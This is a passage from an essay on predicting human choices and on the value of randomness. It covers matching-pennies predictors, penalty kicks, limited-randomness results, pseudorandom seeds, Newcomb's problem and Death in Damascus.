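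Aaronson reports that even a crude program of this kind guesses correctly about 70% of the time, which would earn a matcher $40 per hundred rounds. He couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to 50%, saying he "just used his free will". These results come from a classroom rather than a controlled experiment, but anyone can repeat the test in a few minutes. Keeping 32 running counts in your head is also much harder than following Shannon's 16 bits.

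Breazu and colleagues wrote a program that searches the whole match for the longest earlier stretch of play that resembles the last few rounds, and predicts the move that followed it. It beat Shannon's machine by an average of 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 rounds. They say it usually beat people too, but they played too few games to measure by how much.

Guy Satat's student project at MIT, *Mind Reader*, combines 26 predictors. Some look for a favourite key, some for repeating patterns, and others for reactions to wins and losses, in the style of SEER and Shannon's machine. The program gives more weight to the predictors that have done best so far, much as the weighted majority algorithm does with its experts. Satat also tested it against computer-generated random choices in a race to 500 points, which lasted 997 rounds out of a possible 999. The program was wrong half the time, and none of its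 predictors did noticeably better than the others.

### The patterns people fall into

The best-known mistake people make when trying to be random is alternating too often. A fair coin lands differently from the previous toss half the time. People imitating a coin switch about 60% of the time, because long runs of heads don't look random to them. An opponent who knew only this could guess every time that the next choice would differ from the last, and would earn the $20 per hundred rounds calculated above.

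In *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games* (1992), Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people came somewhat closer to randomness when they played matching pennies against an opponent than when an experimenter asked them to produce a random series. Even in the game, their choices were not fully random.

For *Social Cycling and Conditional Responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (2014), Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with new random pairings within each group every round. Taken together, the students played each move about a third of the time, as the equilibrium strategy requires. But they were more likely to repeat a move after winning with it, and after a loss they tended to shift from rock to paper, paper to scissors, or scissors to rock. Someone who had just lost with rock would therefore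 tend to play paper next, which scissors beats. These were only tendencies, so they would give an opponent an edge, not a certain win.

A player who rotates strictly through rock, paper and scissors plays each exactly a third of the time, as the equilibrium strategy requires, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. The strategy also requires each choice to be independent of everything the opponent has seen.

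Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, studied imaginary players who follow such a bias without exception. One believes in the gambler's fallacy. He thinks the move you have used least is overdue, and plays the move that beats it. If you play rock once and then paper for ever at rock-paper-scissors, he keeps expecting scissors, plays rock to beat it, and loses every time. Blum and Dutz prove that even if you don't know the rules and never find out who won a round, you can win every round against him from round 3n onwards in a game with n moves, which is round nine in a game with three.

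To predict someone who follows a fixed rule, you can list all the rules he might be following, predict whatever most of them imply he will do next, and cross off each rule that turns out wrong. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. With a million candidates, you make at most 19 mistakes before only the right rule remains, and with a billion you make at most 29.

A predictor could learn Nielson's private logic in this way if its list of rules were long enough to include it. Making his rule stranger would delay the predictor very little, because doubling the number of rules on the list adds at most one mistake. But the method can take an enormous amount of computing, and it assumes that he never changes his rule or acts at random.

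### Penalty takers and tennis servers

Professional athletes play games of this kind for high stakes, and some get close to equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 football penalties in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). Most kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is his left. The kicker's chance of scoring depends on which side he chooses and where the goalkeeper goes:

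| | Keeper goes to the kicker's natural side | Keeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 70% | 93% |
| Kick to the other side | 95% | 58% |

As in the hiding game, the best odds make the opponent's two options equally good. If he kicks to his natural side with probability p, that means

70p + 95(1 − p) = 93p + 58(1 − p),

so p is about 0.62. With unrounded figures, the equilibrium is 61.5% for kickers and 58.0% for goalkeepers. Palacios-Huerta found that kickers chose the natural side 60.0% of the time and goalkeepers 57.7%. He also found that players' earlier choices didn't help to predict their next ones.

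By the same numbers, a kicker who picks his side at random with the best odds scores about 80% of the time, however well the goalkeeper knows his habits. If he always used his natural side, goalkeepers would learn to go there and he would score 70%. He would also score at most 70% against a goalkeeper who knew the result of each draw in advance. Randomness therefore adds about ten goals per hundred penalties, as long as the draw stays secret. Most of the kicker's success comes from penalties being hard to save.

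Tennis servers choose between the receiver's left and right many times in a match. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied ten long professional matches in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). Servers won about equally often on either side, as they should in equilibrium. But they switched sides too often for their choices to be random, a mistake students also make in laboratory experiments. Perhaps penalty kicks are easier to randomise because a player may wait weeks between them and so has less chance to fall into a rhythm.

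### Larger models of human choice

Researchers have recently trained much larger models on human decisions. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on them predicted people's choices better than the leading theories in behavioural economics did. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

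Most of the people in these data were not trying to outwit a predictor, so we can't infer from the results how well such a model would do in a long game of matching pennies. But the results show that forecasts of human choice have kept improving with more data, so a person who tries to make random choices in his head can't safely assume that a predictor's accuracy will stop at 70%.

Language models have similar trouble when asked to be random. In *How Random is Random?* (2024), Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg asked several to produce series of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly all the human biases the researchers tested for, often in a stronger form, while the older GPT-3.5 was more random. The bias comes from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. The surrounding software normally uses a pseudorandom generator to pick a word, but if the model gives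 tails a probability of 70% after a head, even a perfect draw will alternate too often. A program that can call a random number generator directly doesn't have this problem.

### Coins, dice and physical noise

A person can avoid his own patterns by using a physical device, even an imperfect one. A tossed coin is slightly more likely to land with the same side up as before the toss. The mathematician Persi Diaconis predicted this from the way a tossed coin wobbles, which makes it spend more of its flight with that side up. IFLScience's *Scientists tossed 350,757 coins and proved coin flips are not 50/50* reports that 48 people tested the prediction by tossing coins of 46 currencies 350,757 times. Kim (2024), in *Heads or Tails?*, puts the advantage at about one percentage point. An opponent who sees the coin before each toss, but not how it lands, could therefore guess right 51% of the time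 and earn $2 per hundred rounds, a tenth of what someone who alternates 60% of the time would lose.

Good Morning America explains von Neumann's trick for removing even a large bias from a coin. You toss the coin twice. If both results are the same, you ignore them and start again. Otherwise you use the first result. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, heads then tails and tails then heads each have a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the choice is fair. One usable result takes an average of 2/0.42 ≈ 4.8 tosses. The trick works only if the tosses are independent and the bias stays the same, so the coin should start with the same side up every time.

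Dice work as well as coins, and many computer chips contain circuits that turn electrical noise into random digits. A sufficiently well-informed predictor would know the result in advance if it could foresee the fall of the die or the noise in the circuit, but whether it could is a question for physics.

### How many coin tosses a long match needs

Tossing a coin for every round is slow, so a player might hope to stretch a few tosses over many rounds. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that a player who has only k fair coin tosses for n rounds will lose at least n − k dollars on average to the best opponent. This opponent has unlimited computing power and knows the player's method. With 60 tosses for 100 rounds, the player loses at least $40 on average.

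The proof uses the same process of elimination as Blum and Dutz's method. The opponent lists all 2⁶⁰ possible results of the player's 60 tosses and works out what the player would do in each case. In every round, the opponent guesses the choice the player would make in most of the remaining cases, then crosses off the cases that the player's actual choice rules out.

Let p be the fraction of the remaining cases on the majority side, which is at least a half. The opponent guesses right with probability p, and so gains an average of 2p − 1 dollars that round. The player's choice also gives away information. The base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining cases starts at 60, and falls on average by

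H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Budinich and Fortnow show that the two amounts, 2p − 1 and H(p), always add up to at least 1. When the cases are evenly split, the opponent gains nothing, but the player uses one bit. When every case implies the same choice, the player uses no bits and loses a dollar. At p = 3/4 the sum is 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Over 100 rounds the total is therefore at least 100. The player's bits account for at most 60 of that, so he loses at least $40 on average.

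He can limit the loss to $40 by tossing a coin for the first 60 rounds and playing heads for the last 40. Spreading out the tosses in any more elaborate way would not reduce the loss against such an opponent.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the result to every repeated two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium needs randomness. The number of random bits the players need grows in proportion to the number of rounds, at a rate that depends on the game. In the hiding game, where the best strategy is to choose Left with probability 3/4, each round needs 0.81 bits, so 100 rounds need 81. The player can follow this strategy by tossing two coins each round and choosing Right only if both land heads, though this uses more tosses than necessary.

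The result doesn't apply to every game. If all the players can do better in some equilibrium than they could guarantee on their own, a fixed number of random bits can be enough for a match of any length. The threat of losing this gain later can keep each player from exploiting the others' predictable moves. In a zero-sum game the players have no shared gain to lose, so this threat doesn't work.

### Short seeds and one-way functions

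Computers usually get random digits from a pseudorandom generator, which uses a fixed rule to expand a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The output isn't truly random, because anyone with the seed can reproduce it, but nobody with limited computing power can tell a good generator's output from truly random digits.

A pseudorandom generator adds no unpredictability beyond that of its seed when the opponent has unlimited computing power. Suppose a player uses a 256-bit seed to generate choices for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies at $1 a round. The opponent can try every seed, rule out those that don't fit the player's choices so far, and use the rest to predict the next choice. This wins the opponent at least $10,000 − $256 = $9,744 on average.

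No physical opponent could search that way. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, and a computer that tested 10²⁷ every second would need more than 10³² times the present age of the universe to try them all. A quantum computer could in principle reduce the search to roughly 10³⁸ steps, still far beyond any machine now imaginable. The remaining danger is a shortcut that finds the seed, or predicts the next digit, without searching.

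Whether such shortcuts always exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because a computer can do it quickly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Budinich and Fortnow consider players whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. If one-way functions exist, such players can use short seeds in a long match and come as close as they like to equilibrium. If they don't exist, no generator is safe. Hubáček and colleagues prove that an opponent with a practical amount of computing power can then gain from any player who uses too little randomness, by gradually reconstructing the random bits behind the player's moves. They leave open how much such an opponent could win.

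Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, a long-standing open problem in computer science. Most cryptographers believe they exist because decades of attempts to break the best candidates have failed. A superintelligence might break those candidates with a method that people have missed, if such a method exists. It could also find a shortcut through a badly designed generator, but not through a function that really is one-way.

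Budinich and Fortnow also describe a method with even shorter seeds, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The method depends on further unproven assumptions, and the player must be able to use more computing time than the opponent, so it would not work for the weaker side in a contest with a superintelligence.

Many real generators are much easier to predict. The standard one in the programming language Python, the Mersenne Twister, was designed for simulations, and anyone who sees 624 of its full outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. A good generator is also easy to predict if its owner chooses the seed carelessly. If he uses his date of birth, for example, a century contains only about 36,500 possible seeds. An opponent who knows the generator and tries them all will guess wrong at most 15 times, and will then win every round.

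## A coin toss in Newcomb's problem and in Death in Damascus

A secret coin toss completely protects a player at matching pennies. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about a predictor in decision theory, it can gain the player very little and may lose them a large sum of money.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box.

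| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box is that, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while two-boxers average $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. Others argue for taking both boxes because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and you get $1,000 more either way.

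Each argument belongs to a theory of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an action by the results you would expect if you learned that you had done it. Under causal decision theory, you judge it by the results it would bring about, and ignore anything it merely reveals about the past. As the statistician Radford Neal explains (Neal, 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*), an evidential decision theorist takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a causal decision theorist takes both however accurate the predictor is.

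Nozick reported on Scientific American readers' letters about the problem in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letter writers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Isaac Asimov would take both as a gesture in favour of free will, although he thought the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, costing him almost a million dollars.

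### "Cheating Omega"

The LessWrong post *Cheating Omega* proposes to beat the predictor, often called Omega in online decision theory, with a quantum coin, whose result is supposed to be unknowable before the toss. The player commits to tossing the coin twice and taking both boxes if it lands tails both times, and one box otherwise, so he one-boxes with probability 75%. Omega can't foresee the tosses, so its best guess is that he will one-box, and it fills the opaque box. He gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 one time in four, which averages $1,000,250.

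A player who two-boxes more often gains more, as long as one-boxing remains the likelier choice. The gain approaches $500 as the odds approach fifty-fifty. The gain remains even if Omega sometimes reverses its prediction at random, because these mistakes cost both players the same amount on average. If Omega does this one time in a hundred, always one-boxing averages $990,000 and tossing the two coins averages $990,250.

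This works only if the player obeys the coin. He knows before the first toss that Omega has probably filled the opaque box, so he will be tempted to ignore the coin and take both boxes. If he would give in, Omega will have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty.

### Four rules for people who randomise

The extra $250 depends on what the predictor does when it foresees that someone will randomise. Take a player whose coin makes him one-box with probability 0.51. Whatever the rule, his average is

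$1,000,000 × (probability that the opaque box is full) + $1,000 × (probability that he takes both boxes).

He takes both boxes 49% of the time, so the second part is always $490. Only the first part depends on the rule.

| What the predictor does | Probability that the opaque box is full | Average for the coin-tosser | Average for a certain one-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the box if one-boxing is the likelier choice | 100% | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 |
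| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | 0% | $490 | $1,000,000 |
| Fills the box with probability 0.51, using its own coin | 51% | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
| Foresees the player's draw and fills the box if he will one-box | 51% | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |

The player's average winnings are the same whether the predictor knows only the odds or knows the draw, because the million and the thousand are separate payments. He receives the million whenever the opaque box is full, whichever choice he makes, and the thousand whenever he takes both boxes, whatever is in the opaque box. His average therefore depends on how often he receives each payment, not on how often he receives both together.

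The individual results do differ. When the predictor knows how the player's coin landed, the player gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. When the predictor uses its own coin, he gets $1,001,000 about a quarter of the time and nothing just as often.

One-boxing with certainty earns far more than tossing a coin under every rule except the likelier-choice rule. If the box is full with the same probability p that you one-box, you average $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), so each percentage point you move from one-boxing to two-boxing costs you $10,000 and gains you $10. Under the likelier-choice rule, each point still gains you $10 but costs nothing until you reach 50%, so tossing a coin can earn you a few hundred dollars more.

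These averages describe what each kind of player receives. They wouldn't persuade a causal decision theorist to one-box, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by the time the player chooses.

### Whether a rule against coins is fair

Nozick had closed this loophole in a note to his 1969 article, as a reader of *Cheating Omega* pointed out. Under his rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise consciously. He put this rule in the main text when he restated the problem in Gardner's column.

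Neal calls the rule against randomising "an unmotivated restriction". He says that penalising people for randomising, which is common in games, is as odd as withholding the million from anyone whose deliberations involved logarithms. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online reference article, objects that the rule makes the payoff depend on how a person decides as well as on what he does. It suggests an Omega that can predict coin tosses instead. Leslie (1991) imagines such a predictor. His narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time.

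But the problem does need some rule for coins. It is a puzzle only if the player believes that, whichever choice he makes, the predictor will probably have foreseen it. Neal shows how a coin can remove that belief. Suppose half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, and always predicts the likelier choice, is right 80% of the time. Yet a player in the first group knows that his opaque box is full. The prediction was right if his coin selects one box and wrong if it selects both. He learns nothing about the box's contents from his choice, so evidential and causal decision theorists no longer disagree about what he should do.

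If the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the player one-boxes, the problem remains without a special penalty for using a coin. Aaronson adopts this rule in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* to stop people from evading the problem, and adds in the comments that the predictor then needs to know only the probabilities. An evidential decision theorist would still one-box with certainty, and a causal decision theorist would still two-box with certainty. The drawback, as Neal notes, is that the predictor's accuracy can fall to a half. Against the 0.51 coin, it matches the player's choice only 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time.

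When readers proposed such rules, *Cheating Omega*'s defender in the comments replied that they had changed the game. A predictor that must make a definite prediction, and aims only to be right as often as possible, would follow the likelier-choice rule. But Omega also decides what goes in the box, and being a good forecaster doesn't require it to pay for a 51% chance of one-boxing as though it were a certainty. A commenter suggested filling the box only for people whose probability of one-boxing is above 99.95%, which would limit the gain from using a coin to at most 50 cents on average.

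Any of the four rules is a legitimate way to complete the story. But tossing a coin succeeds only under the most generous rule, so it can't show that randomness beats a superintelligent predictor. A predictor that wanted people to one-box could make randomising a bad choice without predicting the toss.

### Several imperfect copies of the player

A player without a coin might try to randomise in his head. Neal's example is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Aaronson imagines a player whose mind wanders to an old summer camp. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor can get such choices right only if it follows the thoughts that lead to them. Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor has to simulate the player in so much detail that the simulation is effectively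 a copy of him, so the player can't tell whether he is the original or the copy.

This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. Neal assumes that you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulated one, and that in either case you care about how much the real person gets. If you are real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, your one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

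(1/2 × −$1,000) + (1/2 × $1,000,000) = $499,500.

Neal then considers a predictor that can't copy people perfectly, so it runs three simulations and follows the majority. He assumes that the player knows this, and that the real player and each simulation randomise separately, each one-boxing with the same probability p. At least two of the three simulations one-box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

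and the real player's average is $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p).

This average is highest when p is about 0.99983, so the player should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. He then averages $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than a player who always takes one box.

The gain comes from the majority vote. If each copy two-boxes with a small probability e, the real player gains an average of $1,000 × e from the transparent box. He loses the million only if at least two simulations two-box, which happens with a probability of about 3e². When e is 1/6,000, he gains about 17 cents on average and loses about 8 cents from the greater risk that the opaque box is empty. If e were much larger, the loss would outweigh the gain, because doubling e doubles the extra income but quadruples the risk.

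Neal also checks that the player would want to randomise when making the choice himself, not only when someone else works out the averages. The player has a one-in-four chance of being the real player, in which case one-boxing costs him $1,000. He has a three-in-four chance of being a simulation, in which case his choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. Weighing these two cases gives the same p, at which he has no reason to prefer either choice. Randomising gains him only eight cents, which Neal more or less admits is hardly worth the trouble, but that is enough to refute the view that the player and his simulations must all do the same thing.

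The number of simulations links Aaronson's rule to the one in "Cheating Omega". With one simulation, q equals p, so the box is full with the same probability that the player one-boxes, and the coin only loses money. With three simulations the best coin gains eight cents, and with five it gains about $3.87. With a huge number, the majority almost always one-boxes whenever p is clearly above a half, and the gain approaches $500. So a randomiser can gain more against a predictor that runs more simulations to estimate the player's odds more accurately and then follows the majority. The predictor could avoid this by following one simulation picked at random.

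### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought another story about a predictor into decision theory in 1978. In the version in Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Death has an appointment book that lists where each person will die. He fills it in weeks ahead, and it is never wrong. You meet him in the market at Damascus. He is surprised to see you and says he has an appointment with you tomorrow. You remember the old tale of a man who heard this, fled to Aleppo, and met Death there.

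You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death will be waiting in the city where he predicted you would be, and he doesn't tell you which. Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0.

| | Death expected you in Damascus | Death expected you in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| You go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Death in Damascus is matching pennies with Death as the matcher. If he always foresees a deliberate choice, you die whichever city you choose. If you choose by tossing a fair coin and he can't foresee the result, he has to guess the city, and you survive half the time.

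The two tables show why a coin toss helps much more in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the two results in which the prediction is right add up to $1,001,000, and so do the two in which it is wrong. If you toss a fair coin, you average $500,500 whether the predictor foresees every toss or gets every one wrong, so fooling it about the toss gains you nothing. In Damascus, the two results in which Death is right add up to 0, and the two in which he is wrong add up to 20. A coin-tosser averages 0 if Death foresees every toss, 5 if he is right half the time, and 10 if he is always wrong.

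In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives you the $1 million if you seem likely to one-box, so you benefit from being predictable. Tossing a coin can gain you at most the $1,000 in the transparent box, and it puts the million at risk. In Death in Damascus, you live only if Death predicts wrongly, so being predictable gains you nothing. You lose nothing by tossing a coin, since you would otherwise be certain to die.

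### Whether a causal decision theorist would pay for the coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to settle where you go, and Death can't foresee the result. Ahmed thought that anyone sensible would pay, and that causal decision theory must be wrong because its followers would refuse.

Causal decision theorists would refuse to pay for the coin. Let x be the probability you give to Death being in Aleppo. Your action can't change where he is, so on causal reasoning staying in Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). These values add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5. The coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so whatever x is, at least one city looks better than the coin. An evidential decision theorist expects to die in whichever city he chooses deliberately, so he would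 pay for the coin even if the fee were nearly 5.

A causal decision theorist who knows she won't buy the coin still has to decide where to go. If she leans towards either Aleppo or Damascus, she has reason to think that Death is there, and the other city looks better. On a standard account of her deliberation, she keeps adjusting until she is exactly undecided between the two. At that point, Harper said, she "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device", and something other than her reasons has to break the tie.

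That suggests a reply to Ahmed, which Lu develops in *On Dicing with Death* (2018). If your own mind can act as the coin, you don't need to pay a merchant for one. You could also toss one of the pennies you would have paid him.

Whether the reply works depends on what Death can foresee. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes through the four possibilities in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. In his table of results, "the tie-break" is whatever determines an undecided causal decision theorist's choice, and d is the merchant's fee.

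| What Death can foresee | Average for the causal decision theorist | Average for the evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection works only if Death can predict how someone will break the tie but not how the coin will land. This is also the most realistic case, because people's choices are easier to predict than coin tosses. Suppose Death were only as good as Aaronson's classroom program, which was right about 70% of the time. Someone who broke the tie in his head would survive about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin. The coin would be worth up to 2 of the 10 units, but a causal decision theorist who reasoned as above would still refuse to pay for it.

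*Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong page on the original story, describes another way to lose by treating a deliberate choice as a coin toss. Someone offers you a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if you survive. If you think you have an even chance of surviving, the ticket seems worth $5.50, so you buy it. After you choose a city, you realise that Death has probably foreseen your choice and that the ticket is worthless. You sell it back for a cent, losing 99 cents. If you had tossed a coin that Death couldn't foresee, the ticket would have been worth $5.50.

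Schwarz defends causal decision theory in the awkward case by denying that it leads to indecision. If Death can foresee the tie-break, an undecided person expects to die, so any definite plan looks better to her than remaining undecided. But each city looks worse than the other as soon as she settles on it. She can't settle on the coin either. If she is sure she will toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the fee. No decision is stable, and Schwarz suggests that the theory may have no answer, or may need an extra rule for such cases. He concedes that, by one natural measure, tossing the coin is the best of the unstable decisions.

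He makes refusal more appealing by raising the merchant's price to the buyer's arms. An evidential decision theorist may still accept if she values life without arms more than half as much as life with them. But when she is about to accept, she can see that Death's location no longer depends on a forecast of which city she will be in, so she could walk to Aleppo and keep her arms. If she is the kind of person who would do this, though, Death will have foreseen it and gone to Aleppo. Like the player in "Cheating Omega", she benefits from the coin only if she actually leaves the decision to it.

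Lu thinks we intuitively confuse two situations, and illustrates them with a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first situation, the goalkeeper reads your movements as you run up, so you should obviously use the gadget. In the second, he predicts your kick when you first step onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu says the gadget is useless here because the goalkeeper has already decided which way to dive, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

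The comparison is less helpful than it looks. If the goalkeeper really saves 99% of deliberate kicks with his eyes closed, players who use the gadget will score about half the time and players who refuse it will score one time in a hundred. Perhaps the gadget seems pointless because such a goalkeeper is hard to believe in. Lu argues that Death's powers are equally hard to believe in, because past behaviour is a poor guide to how someone will act on meeting Death for the first time, and a perfect simulation of a causal decision theorist's reasoning would only show that she ends up undecided. But a simulation that included whatever breaks the tie would also show what she does.

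Other philosophers accept Ahmed's conclusion and want a different theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) propose functional decision theory, in which you ask what would happen if your way of deciding produced a given answer. Death's forecast depends on your way of deciding, so if you choose Aleppo, Death will be there. If you choose to toss the coin, he can only guess where you will go, so a small fee is well worth paying.

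Lu admits that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death can foresee everything except the merchant's coin. He blames the situation instead of the theory, as two-boxers do when they leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000. The dispute is about whether it is rational to buy the coin.

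## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

Death never lets the traveller see his appointment book. If he did, the traveller could go to the city that isn't listed and live, without needing to toss a coin. A contrarian device follows the same strategy mechanically by reading the prediction and doing the opposite.

Suppose a lamp has a switch with two positions, "will light" and "will stay dark". A predictor must use the switch to announce what the lamp will do at noon. The lamp is wired to light at noon if and only if the switch is set to "will stay dark".

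| Announced prediction | What the lamp does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It will light | Stays dark | Wrong |
| It will stay dark | Lights | Wrong |

The predictor can announce only light or dark, and either announcement makes itself false. If 1 means light, 0 means dark and a is the announcement, the lamp's state is 1 − a. A correct announcement would require a = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/2, but a can only be 0 or 1.

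The lamp contains nothing random. A predictor that has studied the wiring diagram understands the lamp completely, so it knows its own announcement will be wrong. A child standing next to the switch can predict the lamp correctly every time by looking at the switch and saying the opposite.

A predictor has complete control of a lamp that does the opposite of whatever the predictor announces, even though every announcement is false. To have the lamp on at noon, it announces that the lamp will be off. Someone who defies every announced prediction gives the predictor the same control when he has only two options. If he has ten, the announcement rules out only one, and he can choose any of the other nine.

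### Scriven's unpredictable person

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replaced the lamp with a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he takes. Scriven claimed that no predictor, however good, can predict such a person even in principle, whether or not physics involves chance.

Psychologists already knew that a forecast can defeat itself if people hear about it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises the agent expects him to crash again, and may take more care and prove the agent wrong.

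The main reply, as with the contrary child and his coat, is that a predictor can keep its forecast secret. Suppose somebody else sets the lamp's switch. The predictor works out how that person will set it, writes down the opposite as its forecast for the lamp, and seals the forecast in an envelope. The lamp is then as easy to predict as an ordinary one. The forecast is also hidden in Newcomb's problem, because the player can't see into the opaque box before choosing.

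A forecast is harder to keep secret once someone acts on it. Scriven pointed out that if one side in a war uses its predictions, the enemy is likely to notice and change its methods or start to randomise. He advised a predictor with secret data not to use the data until it could make a very large gain. So a machine that has never outguessed you may still be able to.

### When the device works out the forecast itself

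Scriven thought that keeping a forecast secret fails if the person can work it out for himself. Suppose he knows all the predictor's data and can calculate everything that follows from them before he has to choose. If the data implied that he would turn left, he would discover this and turn right. The data must therefore either contain a mistake or imply nothing about which way he will turn. If they imply nothing about it, the predictor has no forecast to keep secret.

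He compared this method with tossing a coin. A person who chooses at random among n options still does what the predictor guessed with probability 1/n, and copying the predictor's calculation removes that risk. With two options, copying raises the chance of defying the prediction from 50% to 100%. With 20 options, a random choice already differs from the prediction 95% of the time, so copying adds only five percentage points.

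Reversing its forecast does not help the predictor, as David Lewis and Jane Richardson explained in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The person copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and does the opposite of the final forecast.

Their own objection was that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. To work out what the person will do, the predictor has to copy the person's calculation, and to work out what the predictor will conclude, the person has to copy the predictor's. Suppose, for simplicity, that each side needs one more step than the other to copy the other's work and use the result. If the person can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001. But then the person needs 1,002, so no pair of numbers meets both requirements.

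If the predictor finishes the calculation and the person doesn't, the person never learns the forecast and so can't defy it. If the person has more computing power, the predictor never reaches a forecast and has to guess. So for every predictor there could be a person it can't predict, and for every person there could be a predictor that can predict him. This doesn't establish Scriven's claim, which requires one person whom no predictor could predict.

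Lewis and Richardson also considered a person who can put off his choice for as long as his calculation takes. If he can do that, the predictor can also put off its prediction. Both would then calculate forever without catching up with each other, and the person would never choose.

This is a convincing answer to someone who copies the predictor, but it doesn't apply to the lamp. The lamp calculates nothing, and it defeats a predictor of any size because the predictor gives it the forecast.

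### Ismael on the perfect predictor

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asked what would happen if this intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device built to do the opposite. She assumed a deterministic world, in which the laws of nature and the state of everything at one time fix whatever happens later. It seems that the intelligence must be right and that the device must prove it wrong.

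Part of her solution is that nothing inside the world can have all the information Laplace required. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If a solar flare began five minutes ago, nobody here can know about it yet, although it may disrupt radio signals three minutes from now. The laws can therefore fix the whole future even if nobody inside the world can work it out.

The forecast is also one of the causes of what the device does, so the intelligence has to predict its own forecast to predict the device. It then has to revise that forecast and predict the revised one. Ismael notes that extra time and computing power don't help, because the forecast always arrives before the device acts.

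The limit set by the speed of light rules out a flawless predictor of everything, but it does little to stop a machine from predicting whether a person alone in a room with it will turn left or right in the next minute. Hardly anything that reaches the room from far away in that time will affect the person's choice.

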